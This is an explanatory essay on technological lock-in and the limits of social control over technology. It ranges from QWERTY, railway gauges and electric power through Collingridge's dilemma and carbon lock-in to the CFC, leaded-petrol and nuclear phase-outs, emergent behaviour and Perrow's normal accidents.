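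The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), object that in practice people look ahead and technologies often have owners. Suppose a firm owns B, the better technology, and nobody owns A. The firm could pay the first adopter slightly more than 6 to take B, the second slightly more than 5.7, and so on. After 20 adopters, the firm would have paid about 63, and B would be as good as an unused A. The firm could then collect up to 948 from the remaining 80 adopters by charging them the difference in value between B and A. A firm that foresaw this would have a strong reason to pay the early adopters.

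Liebowitz and Margolis think something like this happened with video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in April 1975, and its rival VHS reached American shops in the summer of 1977. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape, enough to record a whole football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, so Betamax's two-year lead had not locked buyers in. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, writing in an online encyclopedia of economic history, adds that manufacturers and distributors also backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Increasing returns contributed too, but they helped the format that most customers wanted.

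The objection is strong when a technology has an owner who can foresee its value. But nobody owns a convention such as driving on the left, and the owner of a new technology may know no better than anyone else what it will be worth after a hundred adoptions. Buyers who believe A will win may also choose it for that reason, and Arthur's 1989 article finds that rational expectations can strengthen lock-in.

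### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, started with an alphabetical keyboard and spent years rearranging it, reportedly because the metal bars that carried the type kept jamming. The gunmaker Remington agreed to manufacture his machine in 1873.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY became dominant because of events after its introduction. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon appeared with mechanisms that avoided jamming, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was designed for Remington's QWERTY layout from the start.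 Offices wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while trained typists could not easily change their habits. David stresses that nobody designed this larger system of makers, offices, typists and typing schools.

David also thought the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

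*The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) summarises a 1990 article in which Liebowitz and Margolis had already examined this evidence. They found serious flaws in the Navy's method and suspected that Dvorak, who owned the patent and was then the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert, had helped to run the study. In 1956 Earle Strong ran an apparently more careful experiment for an American government agency. He found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was no better than training them further on QWERTY, and that a switch would never pay for itself. Puffert reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at 2 to 6 per cent, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which relied on the role of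 typing schools.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, deny that the layout was an accident. They went through about 600 letters and other papers from Sholes's circle and analysed the machine, in which neighbouring type bars tended to jam. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words, letters with neighbouring bars would come together 146 times on a QWERTY machine, compared with 2,358 times on one with Dvorak's layout. The correspondence contains little about the keyboard, so Galbraith and Kay infer the inventors' intentions mostly from the design. Other researchers, whose work Smithsonian Magazine describes, attribute the layout to the needs of telegraph operators rather than to jamming.

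The count is good evidence that QWERTY suited Sholes's machine, but it does little to weaken David's argument, because a layout can stay in use after the machine it suited is gone. Arthur had called this the most common kind of lock-in, in which people choose a technology for good reasons and keep using it after those reasons no longer apply.

How hard it is to switch layouts matters more to the question of control than where the layout came from. Anyone can now set a computer to Dvorak's layout in a few seconds, but hardly anyone does. If the gain is as small as Liebowitz and Margolis say, people keep QWERTY because changing isn't worth the trouble, and its dominance doesn't stop them from getting anything they want.

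### Tests in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which of two technologies is better, a question historians can argue about indefinitely. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had people choose between two trading platforms, one of which was better for everyone if all of them used it. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that 80 participants played in groups of four, for 15 rounds at a time. For the first five rounds only one platform was open, in most cases the worse one. After that, players could choose either.

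Each group consisted of two pairs, like two buyers and two sellers. Players earned more when the other pair joined them on a platform and less when their own partner did, because partners competed with each other. After fees, one version of the game paid as follows:

| Where the players are | Points for each player |
|---|---|
| All four on the better platform | 9 |
| All four on the worse platform | 7 |
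| One player alone on either platform | 1 (for that player) |

No group of four players stayed on the worse platform for good in any of the 60 runs. Standard theory allows a group to do so, because a player who leaves alone when all four are there falls from 7 points to 1. Even when the better platform arrived late and charged a higher fee, it had 90 per cent of the market after four rounds. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) also found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

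Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway and got much the same result with the original payoffs. They then changed one number in the version above. A player who joined both members of the other pair on the worse platform, without her own partner, would now earn 19 points instead of 8. No group can settle into this arrangement, because her partner, left alone on the other platform, would do better to follow her, so the change should have made no difference. But where the worse platform had opened first, the better one's share stayed below 30 per cent over the last ten rounds.

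Heggedal and Helland do not count these failures as QWERTY outcomes, because the groups did not settle on the worse platform either. With the changed payoffs, 27 per cent of players still switched platforms from one round to the next in the final set of rounds. But players were about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had opened first.

These experiments suggest that a head start alone is unlikely to trap a small, well-informed group. They are much weaker evidence about the people in Arthur's model, who choose once and keep what they chose. In the laboratory, a player who tries the better platform alone loses 6 points for one round. If the others then follow, she gains 2 points a round and recovers the loss in three rounds. A typist loses more by trying Dvorak's layout, and she can't show thousands of employers and other typists that she has tried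 it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on path dependence mix up three claims, and that evidence for the weaker ones makes the strongest seem more plausible than it is. They separate them by degree:

- **First degree.** Early events determine which option people end up with, but it is as good as the alternatives. Driving on the left is an example.
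- **Second degree.** The option turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree.** The option is worse than an alternative that people know about, or once knew about, and could reach at a cost worth paying. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error "remediable", and they doubt that anyone has documented a convincing case.

The degrees of path dependence measure efficiency, and they don't correspond exactly to degrees of control. First-degree path dependence gives nobody a reason to complain, even though no driver can change which side of the road people drive on. Second-degree path dependence may show that people lacked control when they made the original choice, because they could not foresee its consequences. It doesn't show that they lack control now, since they may be able to switch and reasonably decide that it isn't worth it.

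However, Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of getting people to agree as an ordinary cost of switching. The commuters who all take the shortcut are therefore in an efficient situation if organising them would cost more than the time saved is worth. Yet those commuters do not control how long their journey takes. A claim of lost control therefore requires a known alternative that people want and could have if they acted together, but cannot bring about. Third-degree path dependence fits this description if the people who want the change are not the ones who could make it. Some cases that Liebowitz and Margolis would not count as errors, because agreement costs too much, also fit it.

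It also matters who could apply the remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis ask only for "some feasible arrangement", such as a firm's introductory discount or a government policy, whose gains exceed all its costs, including administration. If one user can correct the error, users have not lost control. If only a firm can, its customers depend on what the firm finds profitable. If only a state can, the state controls the outcome, whether or not it acts, and customers and firms do not. An error that is remediable today can't show that a technology has escaped everybody's control, because by definition somebody could correct it. To support that larger claim, one would have to show that users, firms and states would all fail.

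### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Puffert's main example of path dependence is the railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Over half of the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson knew it from a primitive tramway that served coal mines near Newcastle, and he used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would choose a wider gauge if they could start again.

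The railway gauge of the 1830s has outlasted all the original track and rolling stock because a railway replaces its carriages and track at different times, and each replacement has to fit what is already there. Railways also want their trains to run onto neighbouring lines. Each company controlled its own line and could choose any gauge, but a company that changed by itself would have cut its line off from its neighbours'.

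North America had six widely used track gauges by the 1870s. When long-distance traffic grew, the railways quickly adopted a common standard, partly by merging into larger systems and partly by cooperating as independent companies. In other places, the networks had grown too large before anybody saw the value of a common gauge. Spain has kept its own because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert blames most of the remaining inefficiency on the early builders' inability to foresee how the networks would develop, which makes it second-degree path dependence. Spain's government could presumably still change the gauge if it were willing to pay, so it retains some control.

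British coal wagons come closer to the third degree. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915 as "silly little bobtailed carriages". Many belonged to collieries, which had good reasons to own wagons in the middle of the nineteenth century. By law, a railway company had to haul even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Replacing wagons would also have saved the company little until most of the old ones were gone.

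According to Peter Scott's research, reported by Puffert, larger modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for delivering small loads, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from this. The small wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

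Liebowitz and Margolis could still deny that the error was fixable before then, because Scott did not work out whether the gains would have covered the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons. That calculation would have made little difference to the railway companies, because they could scrap only their own wagons and most of the savings depended on wagons they did not own.

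## Why grown systems are hard to change, and cases where they were changed

Nationalisation gave the wagons, the railways and the mines a single owner, who could scrap equipment that the railway companies could not. London's electricity supply also had too many owners in the early twentieth century. The American historian Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counts 65 suppliers in greater London, running 70 power stations at ten different frequencies. A Londoner might use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read in the evening. Chicago had one system with a few large stations, and its power was cheaper.

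Britain's power systems differed from America's because of Parliament's laws, since British engineers were as good as American ones. From 1882 onwards, these laws kept electricity suppliers within local government boundaries so that local governments could regulate them or buy them out. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained that the boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Parliament succeeded in protecting local government, which shows that it had some control over the young system. Electricity was expensive as a result, and *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* adds that this held back London's industry.

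### How electric power gained momentum

Hughes called the people who put large systems together "system builders". Samuel Insull, who took over a small Chicago power company in 1892, was one of them. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe how he adopted steam turbines and alternating current, which travels well over long distances, and by 1907 had merged the city's competing suppliers into a virtual monopoly. Insull also treated the law as part of the system. As early as 1898 he argued for state regulation, because a regulated monopoly would be safe from rivals and from takeover by the city, and investors would lend to it at lower interest rates.

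As a system grows, some part usually lags and holds back the rest. Hughes called such a part a reverse salient, a military term for an awkward bulge in a front line. In Edison's lighting system it was the filament, which burned out too soon. Hughes found another in the magnetic compass on ships. Iron hulls and electric motors disturbed it, and longer-range guns made its errors matter more. By choosing iron, shipbuilders had unintentionally helped prompt Elmer Sperry and other inventors to develop the gyrocompass, which does not rely on magnetism.

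By the 1920s, American electric power had what Hughes called momentum, a growing resistance to any change of direction. According to Hirsh and Sovacool, this momentum included billions of dollars' worth of turbines and cables, and engineers whom universities had trained to build more of the same. Banks earned money from lending to power companies, and manufacturers from supplying them. Regulators enjoyed the prestige of overseeing a successful industry and rarely challenged it. Customers had little reason to complain, since the household price of a kilowatt-hour fell from about 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 money. Managers welcomed what Hughes called conservative inventions, which improved the existing system, and resisted radical ones, which might replace it.

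A power company would stop within weeks if nobody bought fuel or paid the staff, whereas a moving body keeps going without a push, so the comparison between them is misleading in this respect. Electric power kept its direction because thousands of people had reasons to keep pushing it the same way, and any of those reasons can change without the others changing.

Hughes thought that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, and that the balance shifts as the system matures. In 1882, for example, Parliament could draw boundaries for electrical networks that hardly existed. By 1960 Americans had arranged their factories and kitchens around cheap power from large stations. Even so, Hughes wrote that "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion" could change a mature system's momentum.

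Something like this happened to the American power companies. In the 1960s their most efficient turbines broke down so often that managers stopped ordering them, and the largest units were unreliable too. The energy crisis of 1973 raised the price of fuel, and customers used less electricity. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, an obscure part of which required the companies to buy power from small independent plants. Many of these plants also sold their leftover heat to factories, which made them efficient enough to compete. That left little reason to protect a monopoly in generating power, and in the 1990s many states began to open the business to competition.

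Hirsh and Sovacool rightly treat this as a change of momentum that people brought about, but they also call it unintended. A mature system can change in a direction nobody chose. Congress had not set out to end the monopoly, so the episode is poor evidence that anyone controlled the system.

In a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, the interviewer reports Hughes's conviction that technology is "quite tamable", provided that people keep track of how it has interacted with society. The evidence is the English town councils that delayed electrification for years. But those councils were dealing with a young system, which by Hughes's own theory is easier to change. Of older technologies, he says in the same interview that they have a "tremendous momentum" and that radical swerves are few. Americans went on driving big cars, designed when fuel was cheap,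 long after oil had become harder to get.

### After a system matures

Hughes's phases run from invention through growth to momentum and "style", the local character a system takes on in a particular country. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add three later phases.

In reconfiguration, the people who run a system adapt it and mostly keep control. They may connect national networks or use their size to choose their customers. British utilities, for example, used high deposits and prepayment meters to ease out poor households that brought in little profit.

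In contestation, somebody disputes an incumbent's control of the system. South Africa's state electricity monopoly, Eskom, faced such a dispute after 2011, when a government programme contracted for over 5,000 megawatts from 77 independent projects, many of them wind and solar. Eskom delayed signing the contracts. A disaster can bring control into dispute much faster. After a broken rail caused the Hatfield train crash in October 2000, inspectors found about 3,400 cracked sites on the British network by the end of November, and the crisis led to a restructuring of the whole railway.

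A system in decline shrinks or provides worse service. Roads carried about 10 per cent of French land freight in the 1920s and over half by the 1970s, while the railways' share fell from above 70 per cent to below 40. British coal output dropped from 44 million tonnes in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, after decades of clean-air laws, competition from oil and gas, and a government hostile to the miners' union. Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024.

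Sovacool and colleagues describe decline as a loss of control over the system. The people who run the system lose that control, but decline alone doesn't show whether anyone else gains it. French governments built motorways and families bought cars, but probably few of them meant to shrink the railways. British ministers, by contrast, did mean to reduce coal use, at least some of the time.

These later phases also count against the strongest versions of momentum. *Momentum*, a short essay on Hughes's idea, claims that once people choose a path, they cannot return to the alternatives they rejected. The electric car is a counterexample, although its return took about a hundred years. It lost to petrol early in the twentieth century, and by 2024 more than one in five new cars sold worldwide were battery-electric or plug-in hybrids.

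### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if young systems are easier to shape, people usually don't shape them early, and Collingridge (1980) explained why in *The social control of technology*. In the early stages of a technology, when people can control it, they cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He thought this made control difficult, and often impossible.

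His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the suburbs. Seventy years later the effects were obvious, but changing the car meant changing many things that had come to depend on it.

In Collingridge's dilemma, people can control a technology if they learn enough to justify acting before changing it becomes more expensive or disruptive than they will accept. Collingridge feared that this knowledge normally comes too late. Better forecasting would provide it earlier, but he had little faith in forecasting, so he proposed extending the time in which people could still make changes.

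He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If such a decision turns out to be a mistake, people can find out quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. In practice this means keeping several options open, avoiding large sunk costs, and favouring many small units over a few big ones. He was particularly suspicious of equipment that takes years to build and has no other use.

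Power stations are an example of what he had in mind. Suppose a company expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts over ten years. It can commit now to one large station for $1,000 million, or order 100-megawatt stations one at a time for $120 million each. The small stations cost more per megawatt, but the company can stop ordering them if demand grows more slowly than expected.

| Total cost | Demand grows by 300 MW | Demand grows by 1,000 MW |
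|---|---|---|
| One large station | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Small stations, as needed | $360 million | $1,200 million |

Flexibility costs $200 million if the forecast is right and saves $640 million if growth is slow.

Collingridge thought planners tend to miss this because of what he called the hedging circle. They fear blackouts more than idle equipment, so they forecast high demand and build a lot of capacity. The plentiful supply then encourages people to use more electricity, and the forecast comes true.

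#### Whether corrigible decisions escape the dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to buy without the predictions that Collingridge ruled out. The example bears this out. If p is the chance of slow growth, the small stations are cheaper on average when

1,200 − 840p < 1,000

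which is to say when p is more than about 0.24. A company with no idea of p cannot do this sum.

Collingridge's partial answer is that the company can compare the worst mistakes without knowing p. The worst mistake wastes $640 million with the large station and $200 million with the small ones, which is a reason to choose the small ones. But the comparison still requires a list of what might go wrong and the cost of each item, and for a really new technology both are missing. As Croy points out, if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to watch for it either.

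Croy himself thinks the dilemma ignores intermediate cases. People learn about a technology gradually, and for many technologies they know something useful while change is still practical. He recommends making sure that some of the options under development, but not necessarily all, are easy to correct. This seems sensible, though it helps most with technologies that resemble older ones.

Collingridge's advice is also hard to apply because it concerns decisions, and a system can become entrenched even if every decision can be corrected. A car buyer, for example, quickly learns whether the car suits her and can sell it within a week. But millions of these purchases helped produce suburbs that are very hard to undo. To apply his advice to the car system, somebody would have had to track the total number of purchases and be able to limit it. Collingridge wanted the people affected by established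 technologies to take part in a continuing public debate about them. Genus and Stirling observe that he did not explain how to identify these people or give them real influence.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concluded that its most extreme form is false. New technologies often do harm by familiar routes, such as smoke or toxic waste, which regulators can recognise without fully understanding the technology. Even so, regulators tend to act late. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up. The hardest cases have involved harm through a previously unknown mechanism.

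Most of the successes Parson cites concern what a system emits or how often it fails. A rule on exhaust fumes gives a government control over the fumes but not over the number of cars, which nobody in particular controls.

### Carbon lock-in

Fossil fuels are the largest example of a system that people know is harmful but have found hard to change. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that increasing returns to technologies only partly explain this difficulty. Governments, firms and professions also grow up around a technology and then support it, an arrangement Unruh called a techno-institutional complex. In the United States, for example, a federal tax on motor fuel has helped pay for highways since 1956, so driving raises money for roads, and more roads make it easier to drive.

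As evidence that something is wrong, Unruh points out that people pass up savings. In 1980 the British Department of Energy identified cost-effective measures that would reduce the energy used per unit of output by 20 per cent. Ten years later, after the country had adopted them, another study found that a further 20 per cent could be saved. Some economists reply that measures which really saved money would spread without help, so these must have hidden costs. Unruh admits that research had not settled the matter. The dispute is much the same as the one over the QWERTY keyboard, but more is at stake because the damage from carbon dioxide falls largely on people other than the buyer of the fuel.

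Unruh described lock-in as persistent but not permanent. In a later article (2002), he argued that industrial countries may need a push from outside the complex of technologies and institutions to escape lock-in. *Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, argues that carbon-emitting systems are especially prone to entrenchment because their equipment is expensive and lasts a long time.

Researchers measure part of this by calculating committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it as long and as hard as usual. A 1,000-megawatt coal station that runs 60 per cent of the time emits about 5 million tonnes a year. If it has 30 years left, its committed emissions are about 150 million tonnes. Adding up the committed emissions of every power station, factory, vehicle and boiler in the world gives the global figure.

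*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target* (Tong, 2019) puts committed emissions at about 658 billion tonnes, and cites a 2010 estimate of roughly 500 billion. The latest figure from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, is 660 billion tonnes, counting from 2018, with a range of 460 to 890 billion. It comes from the panel's 2022 assessment. In scenarios that hold warming to 1.5 °C, total future emissions are about 510 billion tonnes. Including planned power stations raises the committed amount to 850 billion.

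Annual emissions have kept growing since then. UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) reports a projection of 38.1 billion tonnes for that year. At that rate, 660 billion tonnes equals about 17 years of emissions.

The calculation of "committed" emissions is a forecast of what owners will do, although the word can suggest that the emissions are physically inevitable. If a government closes a coal station ten years early, ten years of its emissions come off the total, and somebody loses ten years of income from it. The figure therefore measures how much people would have to give up to avoid the emissions, and doesn't show that avoiding them is impossible.

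### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments have sometimes ended a widespread technology on purpose. The best-known case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs were the coolant in refrigerators and the propellant in spray cans, and people had thought them harmless. This was one of Parson's hard cases because the mechanism was new.

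The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve the production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They then tightened the treaty repeatedly, ending nearly all production in rich countries by 1996 and in the rest of the world by 2010.

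A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. This made CFCs easier to phase out, because governments had few firms to watch and those firms expected to sell the replacements. In 1987 the replacements were more expensive and not ready for every use, so no company had much reason to finish developing them while its rivals could still sell CFCs. Like the Swedish drivers before 1967, each company needed to know that the others would switch too. The Montreal Protocol gave them a shared deadline, barred trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs.

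Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. In a 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. But emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

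The world phased out chlorofluorocarbons but kept refrigeration, which has expanded enormously. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those as well. Collingridge recommended roughly this kind of arrangement, in which a body stays in session and can correct its earlier decisions. The governments controlled which gases the industry used without trying to control how many air conditioners people bought.

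### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale two years later. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to control. Workers who made the additive died in 1924, and at a government conference in 1925 public-health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would expose everybody to lead.

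The industry won the argument and held its position for about forty years. It paid for the research of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead exposure, whose findings led to an incorrect safety threshold. Genus and Stirling report that the domination of a field by a few experts is now called the "Kehoe" problem. The dangers of leaded petrol were arguably known by 1925, while the technology was still young, but the people who knew about them did not have the power to act.

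The phase-out of leaded petrol began in the United States in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

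Only a handful of companies made the lead additive that stopped petrol engines knocking. Refiners had other ways to prevent knocking, which added a little to the price of fuel, and drivers hardly had to change anything. Leaded fuel is now gone except in some small aircraft, and American regulators hope to end that use by 2030. People kept driving petrol cars without it, and there are many more of these cars now than in 1975.

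### Nuclear power in Germany and Japan

Germany decided to stop using nuclear power, backtracked, and then decided to stop again. A law of 2002 limited the lifetimes of the country's reactors. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended them by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and within months the same government had permanently closed eight of Germany's 17 reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the other nine. The loss of Russian gas delayed the closure of the last three until 15 April 2023.

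Four companies ran the German reactors, which supplied about 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2010. The state had authority over all four and eventually agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. Renewable sources were ready to replace only part of the reactors' output, so coal and gas stations ran more in the first years than they would have if the reactors had stayed open. Renewables now supply more than half of German electricity. In January 2026 the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but none of the reactors has run since 2023, and their owners are dismantling them.

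Japan never made such a clear decision. Before the accident, its 54 reactors supplied a little over a quarter of its electricity. Operators shut them down one by one for routine inspections, then could not restart them because local leaders withheld consent and a new regulator was writing stricter rules. By May 2012 all had stopped. Two ran again for a little over a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

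Japan went almost two years without nuclear power, though Doug Hill cites it as a country that found nuclear power too disruptive to give up. Power companies burned more imported gas, coal and oil, households and firms used less electricity, and the country still had enough. The difficulty was paying for the fuel year after year.

Restarts have been slow. By the end of 2024, operators had restarted 14 reactors and marked more than 20 for dismantling. In January 2026 TEPCO, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. It halted the reactor almost immediately because of an alarm, and tried again in February. Nuclear power now supplies around a tenth of Japan's electricity. In 2012 the government hoped to phase it out in the 2030s, but it now wants nuclear power to supply about 20 per cent by 2040.

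It is hard to say who controlled this. Stopping the reactors turned out to be much easier than settling on a nuclear policy. About ten companies owned the reactors, and none could restart one alone. Governors, judges and the regulator could each keep a reactor shut, but none of them could decide how much nuclear power Japan would have. National governments set targets for both expanding and reducing nuclear power, and have come nowhere near meeting them on time.

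The grid kept running in both countries, with other fuels replacing uranium. Germany closed all its nuclear power stations, though it still imports some electricity from neighbours that have reactors. Japan suspended its use of nuclear power and is partly restoring it.

### Easy cases and forgotten ones

CFCs and leaded petrol had few producers, and the public barely noticed the substitutes. Fossil fuels have thousands of producers, including governments that depend on the revenue, and these fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. So the ozone treaty is good evidence that states can eliminate a type of product worldwide, but much weaker evidence that they could eliminate coal and oil. People who want to show that global control is possible naturally cite the cases where it worked, and these tend to be the easy ones.

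There is also a bias in the other direction, because the systems that come to mind as unstoppable are the ones that nobody stopped. Sovacool and colleagues describe the jitneys, unlicensed petrol-driven taxis that spread through American towns around 1914. Some streetcar companies lost as many as half their passengers to jitneys before legal action put most of the jitneys out of business. Hardly anyone now thinks of the jitney as a technology that society brought under control. Most of the electric streetcars have since gone too, although nearly all American towns of more than 10,000 people had them before the First World War.

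A fairer test would start from a list of attempts, drawn up without regard to how they ended. Decisions to give up nuclear power come close, because governments announce them in public:

| Country | Decision to give up nuclear power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Voters rejected the first plant in 1978, after its completion | It never opened |
| Sweden | Phase-out by 2010, after a referendum in 1980 | Abandoned; six reactors still run |
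| Italy | Referendum in 1987 | Last reactors closed in 1990 |
| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Belgium | Law of 2003, for closure by 2025 | Parliament repealed it in 2025 |

Three of the five countries carried out the decision and two abandoned it. Austria, with the youngest system, found it easiest, as Hughes would have expected. Italy had only a few reactors. Germany had 17, and its exit took more than twenty years from the first law. Sweden and Belgium, which got around half of their electricity from nuclear power, kept at least some of their reactors.

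Five countries are too few to estimate a success rate, and the list covers only one technology, with large, visible plants that a government can close by law. Not every reversal was a failure of control, either. If Swedes came to prefer keeping their reactors, abandoning the phase-out was a change of goal, which a controller is entitled to make. They lost control only if they still wanted to close the reactors but could not.

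## When every part works as designed and the whole misbehaves

The governments that decided about nuclear power knew roughly what a reactor would do. But people can also lose control of a system because it does something nobody expected, even when every machine in it works and every operator does their job.

A small case happened on Amazon in April 2011. Two booksellers were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen watched their prices and worked out that one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, while the rival's software set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by

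0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and there was about one round a day. A price growing at that rate goes from $100 to over $1 million in 39 days. The dearer copy reached $23,698,655.93, plus shipping, before somebody noticed and one seller cut its price to $106.23.

Each formula makes sense on its own. Undercutting the rival slightly puts a seller at the top of the list, and Eisen guessed that the seller with the higher price did not own the book and planned to buy it from the other if an order came in. Neither seller intended the price to rise by 27 per cent a day. The rise was emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and which no part has or was designed to produce.

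### What people can work out in advance

Anyone who had seen both formulas could have predicted the rise with a pocket calculator. Other emergent behaviour is harder to predict. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, each square on a grid is either live or dead. A live square survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and in practice the way to find this out is to run them all.

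The philosopher Mark Bedau called behaviour of this kind weakly emergent. It follows from the parts and their rules, but people can derive it only by simulation. Strongly emergent behaviour would not follow from the parts even in principle. In 1925, C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who knew the exact structure of ammonia, and argued that it still couldn't predict how ammonia smells. Whether anything is strongly emergent is controversial. David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case.

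The argument about control needs only weak emergence. A controller who relies on prediction must know what a system will do early enough to act. If the only way to find out is to run the system, the knowledge may come too late, even if a being with unlimited calculating power could have worked it out earlier. Real systems are harder to predict than the Game of Life, because nobody has a complete list of the rules that drivers or traders follow. Strong emergence would add little to the difficulty, because an effect that can't be deduced from the parts can still be expected once it has been observed. Someone who has smelled ammonia once, for example, can keep the bottle shut next time.

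### Broken parts, many parts and interacting parts

Emergent misbehaviour differs from a component failure, such as the broken rail at Hatfield, because there is no broken part to replace. It also differs from mere complication. A mechanical watch may have more than a hundred parts, but a watchmaker can explain what each one does. The road network in Braess's paradox has only five roads, yet its extra delay is emergent.

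The difference affects how engineers look for danger. They have traditionally traced a possible accident back to the failures that would cause it. If a tank overflows only when two independent valves both fail, and each fails one time in a hundred, the chance of an overflow is one in 10,000. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods miss hazards that come from interactions when no component has failed.

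NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in December 1999, was probably lost even though its parts worked as designed. Investigators thought that when the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt made sensors in them signal briefly that the feet had touched the ground. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew the sensors could give this kind of false signal, and the software followed its written requirements, so more reliable parts would not have saved the lander.

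### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that unexpected interactions will cause accidents in some technologies however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for over two hours. Meanwhile, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument reading suggested that the reactor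 had too much water. About half the core melted.

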